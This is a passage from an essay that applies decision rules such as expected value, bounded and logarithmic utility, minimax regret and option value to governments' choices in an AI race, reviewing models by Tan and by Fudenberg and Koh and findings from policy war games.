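According to a forum summary, Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues for a middle position, in which critics of fanaticism allow people to accept or refuse such long shots instead of requiring them to refuse.

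### Ignoring very small chances

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The naturalist Buffon made a similar proposal in 1777, arguing that people may disregard anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. He chose that threshold because it was about the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day, a possibility he noted such men ignore.

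A fixed probability threshold can exclude every possible outcome. Any particular order of 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so someone who ignored all outcomes below Buffon's threshold would have to ignore every order a shuffle could produce. In the same way, an analyst can push a danger below the threshold by dividing it into enough separate dangers.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and uses the extreme ends only to break ties, so the result doesn't depend on how finely an analyst divides them. Where each end begins is still arbitrary, and the rule is an extreme case of timidity.

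Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates two reasons for ignoring a small probability, one for known chances, such as a ticket's chance in a fair lottery, and one for low degrees of belief that reflect ignorance about how the world works. Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion is of the second kind, since he has no record of past wizards to consult, and the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a million.

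### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economics has to account for extreme warming that scientists can't rule out. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) combined 22 studies of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and found roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for greenhouse gases that the warming itself would release, for example from thawing soil, he raised these thresholds to about 11.5°C and 22.6°C. He called estimates of this kind "unbelievably crude".

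The extremes are so high because of feedback. Without it, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.2°C. With a feedback of strength g, the warming is

1.2 / (1 − g).

The formula gives 10°C when g is 0.88 and 22.6°C when g is 0.947. When g is near 1, a small error in measuring the feedback causes a large error in the forecast.

Weitzman's result, which he called the dismal theorem, is about what such tails do to cost-benefit analysis. The poorer people are, the more an extra dollar is worth to them. Under a common assumption (a relative risk aversion of 2), people whose consumption falls to a tenth of its present level value an extra dollar 100 times as much. At a hundredth, they value it 10,000 times as much, and at a thousandth a million times. Suppose these three disasters have probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, all invented, and the pattern continues. They then add

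0.1 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 + … = 10 + 100 + 1,000 + …

to the expected worth of a dollar saved for the future. The sum is infinite, so the analysis would have people today give up almost everything they own to carry slightly more into a ruined future.

With a thin tail, like a bell curve's, the probabilities shrink much faster than the value of a dollar grows, so an analyst can safely cut off the tail. Weitzman argued that this isn't safe for unprecedented disasters. Even if the true distribution is a bell curve, scientists have to estimate its width from limited data. The true width might be much greater than their estimate, and allowing for that possibility makes the tail fat.

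To get a finite answer, he introduced a limit similar to the "value of a statistical life" that governments use in road safety. His version represents how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The policy conclusion depends heavily on this number, which cannot be observed in any market.

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk (Nordhaus, 2010). Such conditions matter a lot in the invented example, where the sum would stop at 1,110 if consumption couldn't fall below a thousandth of today's level.

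Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. The example also partly supports him. About 90% of the 1,110 comes from the worst disaster, so raising the lowest possible level of consumption from a thousandth to a hundredth would reduce the total to 110. Nordhaus shows that the sum need not be infinite, but it can still depend almost entirely on an assumption about the worst case.

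### What the rules recommend for the payoff table

The problem is similar for AI. If better AI speeds up AI research, a small error in estimating that feedback could change the forecast from a plateau to a takeoff. There is also no market price from which to estimate the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

The rules below use the same invented payoffs and odds as the expected-value calculation. In that calculation, a sprint raises the chance of winning a takeoff by 20 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 10 points in case A or 5 points in case B.

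| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Follow | Sprint |
| Expected value, with catastrophe no worse than −1,000 | Sprint | Sprint |
| Expected value, with winning worth no more than 200 | Follow | Follow |
| Logarithmic utility, catastrophe leaves nothing | No answer | No answer |
| Logarithmic utility, catastrophe leaves 1% | Follow | Follow |
| Risk-weighted utility, probabilities squared | Follow | Follow |
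| Maximin | Tie | Tie |
| Minimax regret, takeoff at its expected value | Follow | Sprint |

### Limits on gains and losses

Bounded utility can support either strategy, depending on whether the limit applies to losses or gains. If a government counts catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 instead of 5,000, the sprint in case A is worth 150 in a takeoff and following is worth −100. The most dangerous version of the sprint becomes the better choice because the government no longer counts most of the harm it can do. If the government instead values winning at no more than 200, the sprint in case B is worth −825 and following is worth −740, so following is better. With both limits, the sprint is better in both cases.

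Assuming only that utility is bounded therefore doesn't help an official decide whether to sprint. In case A, sprinting becomes better in a takeoff once catastrophe is valued above −3,500. In case B, following becomes better once winning is worth less than 625. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful about limits on losses, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. If they are right, a government has a better reason to limit the value of gains than of losses, which favours following. But someone who counts only people alive today can reasonably treat extinction as a limited loss.

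### Logarithmic utility and the Kelly rule

Logarithmic utility is also the basis of a betting rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 for gamblers who can repeat a favourable bet. Suppose the bet pays even money and the gambler wins 60% of the time. Staking everything on every round gives the highest expected fortune, 6.2 times the starting amount after ten rounds, but it also gives a 99.4% chance of being broke. Kelly's rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which here means staking 20% of their current money each round. A gambler who does this and wins six rounds out of ten finishes with 22% more money.

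Kelly's rule is attractive for civilisation because a ruined civilisation can't bet again. If each of ten generations accepted a 10% chance of ruin for a large gain, the chance of surviving all ten would be 35%. But Kelly's gambler can choose how much to stake, while a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control stakes everything, including what belongs to other countries. Kelly's argument also relies on there being many rounds. If takeoff happens only once, a government needs a different reason to use logarithms, such as a belief that the same gain matters less to the rich than to the poor.

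Suppose the United States starts with 5,000 units of wealth and we apply logarithms to the table. A catastrophe costing 5,000 leaves nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Both strategies carry some chance of catastrophe, so both have a value of minus infinity, and the rule can't favor a 10% chance of ruin over a 20% chance.

The rule works again if catastrophe leaves some wealth. In a takeoff, the sprint's higher chance of winning adds 0.20 × ln(6,000/4,500), or about 0.058. If catastrophe leaves 50 units, which is 1% of starting wealth, the extra danger in case B subtracts 0.05 × ln(4,500/50), or 0.225, so following is better. Sprinting is better in a takeoff only if catastrophe leaves more than about 28% of starting wealth in case B, or more than about half in case A. Few people would call losing half of a country's wealth a permanent catastrophe.

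Taking logarithms also makes resilience look more valuable. If better preparation raised what a follower had left after a catastrophe from 50 units to 500, it would add 0.10 × ln(10), or 0.23, to the expected logarithm, four times what the sprint gains from its better chance of winning. In plain expected value, the same preparation adds only 45 units, while the better chance of winning adds 300.

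### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a different way to allow for caution, called risk-weighted expected utility. A government using it would start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With a weighting function r, the value of a strategy in a takeoff is

−5,000 + r(chance of avoiding catastrophe) × 4,500 + r(chance of winning) × 1,500.

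If r leaves the probabilities unchanged, the result is ordinary expected value. Buchak discusses a function that squares them, which shrinks small chances of improvement much more than large ones. With that function, following is worth −5,000 + 0.81 × 4,500 + 0.09 × 1,500 = −1,220. The sprint is worth −1,745 in case A and about −1,374 in case B, so following is better in both.

Squaring is a strong form of caution, but following would still be slightly better in case B under a much milder form, in which the government raised each probability to the power of 1.4 instead of 2. The sprint had only a small advantage in that case even when the government was treated as neutral about risk.

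Under Buchak's rule, Pascal should still give his wallet to a mugger who promises him a large enough prize. Squaring reduces the weight of a one-in-a-million chance to a trillionth, but the mugger can offset that by promising a million times more. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule is still reckless unless utility has an upper limit. Critics add that people who follow the rule can be led into a series of choices that leaves them worse off, because they don't judge each part of a gamble separately.

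### Rules that need no probabilities

A government that doesn't trust any odds can use *maximin*, which means choosing the strategy with the least bad worst outcome. Here the strategies tie, since both can end in catastrophe at −5,000. They tie again on the next-worst outcome, at −500. The outcome after that is a stall, where following earns 2 and the sprint loses 10. If the government breaks the tie there, it chooses its strategy for superintelligence based on which option does better when AI progress stalls.

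A strategy's regret on a path is how much worse it does than the best strategy on that path. Under *minimax regret*, the government chooses the strategy whose largest regret across all paths is smallest. The table below uses the expected value of each strategy in a takeoff.

| Regret | Stall | Plateau | Takeoff | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: sprint | 12 | 10 | 150 | 150 |
| Case A: follow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
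| Case B: sprint | 12 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| Case B: follow | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Following has the smaller regret in case A, and sprinting does in case B. The rule doesn't require a probability of takeoff, which is useful when forecasters disagree, but it still requires the odds of winning, losing and catastrophe if takeoff happens.

If the government looks at individual outcomes instead, the answer in case B can change. Suppose the sprint's only effects in a takeoff are to turn some defeats into victories and others into catastrophes. A follower's largest regret would then be 1,500, from missing a victory, while a sprinter's would be 4,500, from causing a catastrophe. Minimax regret would therefore favour following.

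Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose case B has a third strategy that pays 2 in a stall, 100 on a plateau and −600 in a takeoff. Its largest regret is 175, the highest of the three, so the government rejects it. But its high payoff on a plateau raises the sprint's largest regret to 95 and the follower's to 85. Following is now the better choice, even though the payoffs for following and sprinting are the same as before.

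### When the odds are only a range

Many people would rather bet on an urn that they know is half red and half black than on one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose which colour to bet on. Standard expected utility theory does not allow for this *ambiguity aversion*, because it requires a single probability for each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to expected utility. One way to use them is to set a range for each probability, calculate each strategy's lowest expected value within those ranges, and choose the strategy whose lowest value is highest.

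Suppose the government thinks the sprint's chance of catastrophe is between 10% and 20%, but is confident that following carries a 10% chance. At the midpoint, 15%, the sprint is better. An ambiguity-averse government would assume 20% and follow.

In this example, the ambiguity-averse rule favours whichever strategy has the better worst-case estimate, which may not be the more cautious one. The danger to a follower is also uncertain, partly because China might sprint alone and lose control of its system. If following also had a chance of catastrophe of up to 20%, its lowest value in a takeoff would be −950, compared with −650 for the sprint, so the rule would favour the sprint. People who study AI disagree about which strategy has the better worst case.

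Uncertainty about the chance of takeoff can also favour a sprint. Both strategies do worse as takeoff becomes more likely, so a government that puts the chance between 5% and 40% would plan as if it were 40%, well above the 12% at which the sprint in case B breaks even.

### Is betting on takeoff a Pascal's mugging?

Critics of racing and critics of AI safety can both accuse the other side of relying on a version of Pascal's wager. Both sides multiply an enormous stake, world leadership or human extinction, by a probability that nobody can check.

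The objection is weak if it is aimed at takeoff as such, because reasons for ignoring tiny probabilities don't apply to probabilities as large as the ones forecasters give. Pascal thought the mugger had a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. The AI Futures forecasters thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite report a median forecast of around 5% for human extinction from AI. These figures may be much too high, but even the 5% would have to be about 500 times too high to fall below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

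A higher threshold would change the answer, but the ranking would then depend on how outcomes are grouped. Over all three paths, the chance of catastrophe is 3% for following, 4.5% for the sprint in case B and 6% for the sprint in case A. Suppose a government ignores any outcome with a chance below 5%, which is a far higher threshold than anyone sensible would suggest, and rescales the other chances to add up to 1. Following is then worth about 8 and the sprint in case B about 103, while the sprint in case A stays at −194.5. If an official splits the catastrophe in case A into a 3% chance of losing control and a 3% chance of war, both fall below the threshold. The sprint in case A then rises to 112 and ranks above the safer sprint in case B.

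The more serious version of the objection is about how much a policy can affect the outcome. A 30% chance of takeoff doesn't mean that a particular grant or export rule has a 30% chance of deciding how it ends. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the philosopher Dylan Balfour imagines a stranger in a pub who argues for a free pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. Officials can make a similar argument for almost any AI programme.

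One vote almost never decides an election, but the result affects millions of people, and few would call voting a Pascal's mugging. The EA Forum article makes this comparison to defend work on large risks. Small chances can also add up. If 1,000 government measures each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 9.5%. A government that rejected each measure as too unlikely to work would give up that 9.5% chance.

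According to a forum summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging but is not enough to dismiss concern for the far future.

It therefore makes sense to apply any threshold to a strategy as a whole. In the example, the sprint raises the chance of winning a takeoff by 20 percentage points. Since the chance of a takeoff is 30%, the sprint has a 6% chance of changing the result. A superpower's strategy could plausibly have an effect that large. A small country's whole AI budget might not, which could put its government in much the same position as Balfour's drinker.

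When the effect is that small, its direction is as hard to judge as its size. Suppose a research subsidy costs 0.01 on the table's scale and has one chance in 100,000 of turning defeat in a takeoff into victory. That chance is worth 1,500/100,000, or 0.015, so the subsidy seems worthwhile. But if it also has one chance in 300,000 of turning defeat into catastrophe, the expected harm is 4,500/300,000, also 0.015. The two effects cancel, leaving only the cost. A finance ministry could not use any test or forecast to find out whether either chance was real.

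## Deciding what to commit now and what to keep open

A government can carry out part of its AI strategy now and decide on the rest after seeing how AI develops. Whether that is wise depends on what it would learn by waiting and what it could lose in the meantime, especially if a rival is moving ahead.

### What waiting is worth

*Option value* is what a decision-maker gains by being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose a government is considering a chip plant that costs $10 billion. The plant will be worth $18 billion if demand for AI keeps growing and $4 billion if progress stalls, and the two are equally likely. (These numbers are invented.) In billions of dollars, the expected gain from building today is

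0.5 × (18 − 10) + 0.5 × (4 − 10) = 4 − 3 = 1.

The plant passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if a signpost will show within a year which way demand is going, the government can wait and build only if demand grows. Its expected gain is then 0.5 × $8 billion = $4 billion, which is $3 billion more than if it builds now. The option to wait is worth that $3 billion because it gives the government a 50% chance of avoiding a $6 billion loss.

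Real signposts are less reliable. If this one is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 6) = 2.6. If it is right less than about 57% of the time, the government would build the plant whatever the signpost showed, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

If opening a year late in a growing market loses $3 billion, waiting for the 80% signpost is worth only $1.4 billion. The government could do better by spending $0.5 billion now on the design, permits and power connection, so that the plant can still open on time. That is worth $2.6 billion − $0.5 billion = $2.1 billion, more than either building today or simply waiting.

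A signpost can have no value to a government deciding whether to sprint. In case B of the payoff table, sprinting is 15.1 better than following when takeoff has a 30% chance. Suppose the government waits for a signpost that has a 50% chance of appearing before a takeoff, 10% before a plateau and 5% before a stall. If the signpost doesn't appear, the chance of takeoff falls to 19%, which is still above the 12% at which sprinting breaks even, so the government would sprint whether or not it appeared. The signpost has no value in case A either, because the government would follow regardless.

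Evidence about how dangerous a sprint would be is worth more. If cases A and B are equally likely, sprinting is about 18.7 worse than following on average, so the government follows. If research could first show which case is true, the government would sprint only in case B and gain an average of 7.6. With these numbers, the government should fund research into whether people can control advanced AI before it funds monitoring for that signpost.

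### Sullivan and Feldman's procedure

Sullivan and Feldman offer a way to make such choices without calculating option values. Officials begin with a base case, the world they consider most likely, and ask whether each major policy makes sense in it. They then consider the worlds that could hurt the United States most, such as a race with China to build a superintelligence that is hard to copy. Even if those worlds seem unlikely, officials should work out what could prevent or soften the worst outcomes in them.

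The last step is to hedge. Officials identify which policies work in several scenarios, which they could reverse if their expectations changed, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong.

Suppose the base case is that AI is bounded and easy to copy, and that China is racing. Publishing the weights of a good American model then makes sense, because other countries may adopt it instead of a Chinese one. But if superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, publishing the weights could help rivals catch up, and nobody can recall them. Financing data centres in friendly countries also suits the base case, and the data centres would still be useful in most other scenarios if their owners could protect them. A cautious government would therefore finance data centres before publishing its best models.

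Searching for dangerous worlds corrects a weakness in starting from the most likely one. In the payoff table, a plateau is the most likely path, and following is the better strategy on it. But in case B, the sprint has the higher expected value because of the payoffs in a takeoff. Officials who tested policies only against a plateau would miss this. Sullivan and Feldman don't say how much to spend preparing for unlikely worlds, so a government still needs rough odds and payoffs to set a budget.

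Under the proposal, the government would have a plan ready for each of the eight possible worlds. The National Security Council would test policies against these worlds, and intelligence agencies would update the odds of each by tracking the pace of AI progress, how quickly others copy new capabilities, and changes in Chinese investment.

### Which measures can wait

Some decisions are hard to reverse even when the government can get its money back. The United States could cancel a crash programme, but China might continue the one it started in response. Congress could repeal export controls, but the Chinese chip plants the controls encouraged would remain.

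The table sorts some common proposals by how easily a government could undo them and in which scenarios they would be useful. The classification is a judgement, and details such as a plant's location could change it.

| Measure | Can the government undo it? | Where it pays | What to do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Not easily, but other users can buy the electricity | All three paths, though least in a stall | Build, and connect it to the general grid |
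| Model security | Yes, but it takes a long time to build | Takeoff; a plateau where models are dangerous or hard to copy | Start |
| Chip plants | No, except at a large loss | Plateau and takeoff | Prepare sites and build in stages |
| Verification research | Yes, at little cost | Takeoff and a dangerous plateau | Start |
| Cyber and biological defences | Mostly | All three paths | Start |
| Publishing model weights | No | A mild plateau where copying is easy | Wait for evidence that the model is safe |
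| Crash programme | It can stop spending, but may not be able to stop the rival's response | Takeoff, if the programme adds little danger | Draft plans and legal powers, but don't launch |

The time a measure takes also matters. If a signpost gives one year's warning and a chip plant takes four years to build, a government that waits for the signpost gets its chips three years late. AI companies would likewise need much longer than a few months to secure their models against the most capable states. Verification research, which develops ways to check that a rival is keeping an agreement, is cheap but slow, and negotiators need to know before a crisis whether their inspection equipment works.

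Power supply is the easiest large investment to justify. Sullivan and Feldman include energy among the priorities that hold in most of their scenarios, and warn that a shortage could limit AI progress overall. If AI stalls, factories and households can use the power, provided the plants are connected to the grid and not only to data centres.

### Setting a trigger

A government can decide in advance what evidence would lead it to act. A trigger rule like this makes it harder for officials to reinterpret the evidence later to suit a policy they prefer.

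Governments should usually require a higher chance of success for an irreversible investment than it needs to break even. In the chip plant example, building is better than never building if the chance of growing demand, p, is above 43%. But suppose a completely reliable signpost is a year away, and waiting for it would cost $3 billion if demand grows. In billions of dollars, building today is worth 8p − 6(1 − p), or 14p − 6, and waiting is worth 5p, so building today is better only if p is above 67%. Between 43% and 67%, the government should wait, because building has a positive expected value but waiting has a higher one.

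The rule also has to specify the measurement and who will make it. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was close to the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", but the plausible range extended well to either side. Two honest officials could therefore disagree about whether the company had reached the threshold. It also helps to set a lower threshold for stopping than for starting, so that noisy readings don't repeatedly start and stop a programme.

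### When a rival might move first

Waiting is less attractive when a rival could win in the meantime. Under real options, the standard theory of irreversible investment, waiting is more valuable when uncertainty is greater and mistakes could be larger. Rivals may even all hold back until the outlook is clearer. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this reasoning fails for AGI.

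In his model, either of two countries can deploy AGI, and the first deployment ends the game. As before, π is the chance that the system is aligned, V the economic benefit, S the follower's share, D the damage from a misaligned system and I the investment. The leader and follower can expect

Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − π) × D, is the same for both. When a country compares going first with going second, that cost cancels out. As long as S is below one half, going first is better whenever

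V > I / [(1 − 2S) × π].

A country with no rival would compare deployment with doing nothing, and would deploy only if

V > [I + (1 − π) × D] / [(1 − S) × π].

With π at 0.8, D at 5,000, I at 10 and S at 0, a country that fears its rival deploys if V is above 12.5, although deployment isn't worthwhile in itself until V reaches 1,262.5. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If D doubles to 10,000, the upper limit rises to 2,512.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. An accident that made both governments expect a worse catastrophe would therefore not slow them down.

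Fear can even speed rivals up if each trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose a country thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. With D at 5,000, going first is worth an extra 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 because it keeps the rival from deploying a system the country considers less safe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with D.

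Under nuclear deterrence, unlike in Tan's AGI race, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival also holds back. A more destructive war therefore makes striking first less attractive.

He proposes two main remedies. A regulator could make developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed without a safety certificate. The penalty would have to be twice D to remove the suicide region completely, and he accepts that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe. The countries could instead agree to share the winnings. With the numbers above, the follower's share would have to reach 49.8% to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two countries together. Promising the follower 40% would raise the lower threshold only from 12.5 to 62.5, so a modest concession would achieve little.

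Tan's result depends on what a country thinks will happen if it waits. The cost of ruin cancels because he compares going first with letting an equally unsafe rival deploy at the same moment. If both countries waited and used the time to raise π from 0.8 to 0.9, the expected cost of ruin would fall from 1,000 to 500 and would no longer cancel. Tan also leaves valuing the option to wait to future research. He gives a good reason to go first if a rival is certain to deploy now, but not every race to AGI meets that condition.

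### When rivals can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two AI companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than a racing company. There is no danger while the most advanced system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any moment and end both companies' profits.

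The companies can race at full speed or *pace* themselves, which means keeping the frontier level with safety research. Let α (alpha) be how much a company's own progress increases its profits, β (beta) how much its rival's progress reduces them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed. The results depend on how the annual chance of disaster from racing compares with two cutoffs:

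(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α.

One loss is the profit growth each company gives up if both slow down. The other is what a company gives up if it slows down alone while its rival keeps racing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety research advances at half racing speed, and the danger stays constant once the frontier passes the safe level. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year.

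| Annual chance of disaster from racing | What the companies do in equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race | Slowing down costs more than it protects, even if both do it |
| 5% to 10% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | Slowing down together pays, but slowing down alone doesn't |
| Above 10% | Pace | Even against a racing rival, a company gains by slowing down for a while |

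Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. If it advanced at 90% of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%, because the companies would give up very little growth.

Companies that have already built dangerous systems may keep racing even when the danger is high, because those systems remain dangerous during a pause. Pausing is worthwhile only if safety research can catch up reasonably soon. If the annual chance of disaster is 12% and companies discount future profits by 30% a year, two equally capable companies would pause only if safety research could catch up in less than about 22 months. With a 15% discount rate, they would accept a wait of nearly four years.

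In the middle range, the companies can sustain an agreement to pace development by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. The threat is believable because racing is still the best response to a rival that races. The agreement works badly if a company can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between developing a model internally and deploying it, when the rival can first see it. With the 30% discount rate and a 6% annual chance of disaster, pacing fails if the delay is longer than about ten and a half months. With a 9% annual chance of disaster, it survives a delay of about six years.

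A company that lets outside evaluators such as METR see its internal models could therefore make it easier for its rival to slow down too. But if the chance of disaster is below the first cutoff, transparency makes no difference, because neither company wants to slow down.

An earlier model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows why it matters that the companies can start again. In that model, stopping is permanent. When the danger is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first. Slowing down is much less risky for a company that can resume work.

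### Which model fits the race?

Both models include a shared disaster, but their assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether danger makes rivals careful.

| Question | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| What can each side do? | Deploy once, permanently | Change speed at any time |
| What does second place bring? | Almost nothing | Lower profits, but they continue |
| Does holding back reduce the danger? | No, because the rival deploys immediately | Yes, if it slows the frontier |
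| Can the rival respond to cheating? | No, the game is over | Yes, by racing |
| What does a greater danger do? | It doesn't deter deployment | It makes restraint easier to sustain |

AI development today looks more like the second model. Companies release a series of systems, followers keep earning money, and a laboratory that slows one project can restart it. But Fudenberg and Koh leave out a decisive prize. They model companies that maximise profits, and only suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second has more to fear than a company that expects lower sales.

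The first model would become more realistic if one country approached a takeoff that could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Tan expects inspections to calm a race while both countries are far from AGI. But near the end of the race, a country that is behind and sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. If he is right, governments should negotiate limits while both sides can still slow down and neither expects to win within months.

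### Strategies for not knowing

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. This would also leave its leaders with more choices later.

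Such preparation would reduce the loss from defeat in the payoff table. If that loss fell from 500 to 200, following would be worth −320 in a takeoff. The sprint in case B would also be worth −320, so its advantage of 75 would disappear. Preparation helps the follower more because the follower is more likely to come second. It would help much less against an uncontrolled superintelligence, which might defeat every country's defences.

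In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) want leaders to plan for the hardest cases. They point out that the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's priorities. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but hadn't planned for their most challenging consequences. Chorev and Predd expect some measures that seem unnecessary or infeasible today to look obvious in hindsight.

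That advice helps a government make plans, but not choose which one to carry out. A Chinese lead in superintelligence may call for faster American development, while the prospect of losing control of AI calls for slower development. Officials can prepare for both, but they can't act on both assumptions at once, because that would mean speeding up and slowing down at the same time. They can start with measures that help in either case, such as securing models against theft.

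Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks uncertainty gives rivals a reason to cooperate. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no country can be confident of winning, because nobody knows which technical approach will succeed, what rivals have stolen or how new weapons will perform in war. Confidence about the outcome could even be dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed it was losing might use an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion to destroy its rival's data centres.

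Drexler therefore recommends early work on verification, safety standards and defensive technology. He calls these "zero-regret options" because they would probably benefit everyone and don't require a country to give up its current position. States could keep competing and still make a "late pivot" to cooperation. He expects AI to help by producing provably secure software first, then trustworthy inspection systems, and eventually large amounts of defensive equipment.

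The early steps have small downsides, but "zero-regret" is too strong, because inspectors may learn secrets and researchers who work on verification have less time for other work. The late pivot is even riskier because it may come just when Tan expects a laggard to rush. Fudenberg and Koh's result also implies that only some uncertainty is useful. Uncertainty about who would win a war may discourage both sides from starting one, but it is harder for a nation to hold back when it doesn't know what a rival is building.

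AI Futures' *AI 2040* sets out the most ambitious plan. In its "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Each country can destroy the other's computing power, so neither can break away safely. The countries use the delay to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80000_Hours, 2026). AI Futures recommends Plan A but doesn't expect it to happen.

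Plan A deals with the main obstacles in both race models. Public research shortens the time during which a country can hide its progress, and letting many companies catch up makes second place more valuable. But the plan keeps the choice about superintelligence open by having laboratories publish their methods, which can't be undone. A country that leaves the deal could use those methods, and so could a secret project. If the deal fell apart, the United States would have lost much of its lead.

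The threat to destroy computing power is also disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack one another to control AI, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Without that threat, a deal would need inspections good enough to convince each side that the other was complying.

### What the exercises showed

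These plans assume that officials will recognise an important development and respond in time. Role-playing exercises give some idea of how hard that is.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players represent governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from the game's three senior facilitators, who had run 43 games over nearly four years. Government policy in the games was usually slow and reactive. Officials were still dealing with the effects of one generation of AI when the next arrived.

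Companies often stressed safety to governments but gave it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often deceived one another even after signing them. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the side that thought it was losing often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

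In the games, good outcomes nearly always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came to favour policies that could work across many possible events, much as Sullivan and Feldman do. The games are weak evidence about how often any of this would really happen, because their designers built them partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and the findings come from the facilitators' recollections. The games are more useful for showing where a plan could fail.

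Predd and colleagues ran the RAND exercise *Two Moonshots* six times. A simulated National Security Advisor led the discussion, and participants recommended what the President should do. In the scenario, intelligence agencies first reported that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

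Participants had to judge whether the 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the company was right. Many suggested helping American laboratories with investment, looser energy rules or access to sensitive government data. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They lacked that knowledge themselves, so their prior beliefs shaped their advice. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

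A company that wants public money has a reason to overstate its results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials think there is a 10% chance such a company has built AGI, and that it would announce AGI 90% of the time if it had and 30% of the time if it hadn't. Hearing the announcement should raise their estimate only to 25%. If government scientists then run a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, a positive result raises the estimate to 75% and a negative one lowers it to about 4%.

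The government could use the test to decide whether to begin a crash programme, but only if it already has the staff, computers and permission to examine the model. Another exercise in the series, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, presented officials with a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They first needed to know who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

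## Judging the bets governments are making

Governments mix the strategies in the payoff table, and they control only part of what their countries do. In the United States, companies are sprinting to the frontier with investors' money, while the government tries to slow China down and find foreign customers for American systems. China's government promotes adoption at home and pays for chip factories, while Chinese companies try to catch up with American ones. Most other countries want access to AI built elsewhere.

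### The American bet

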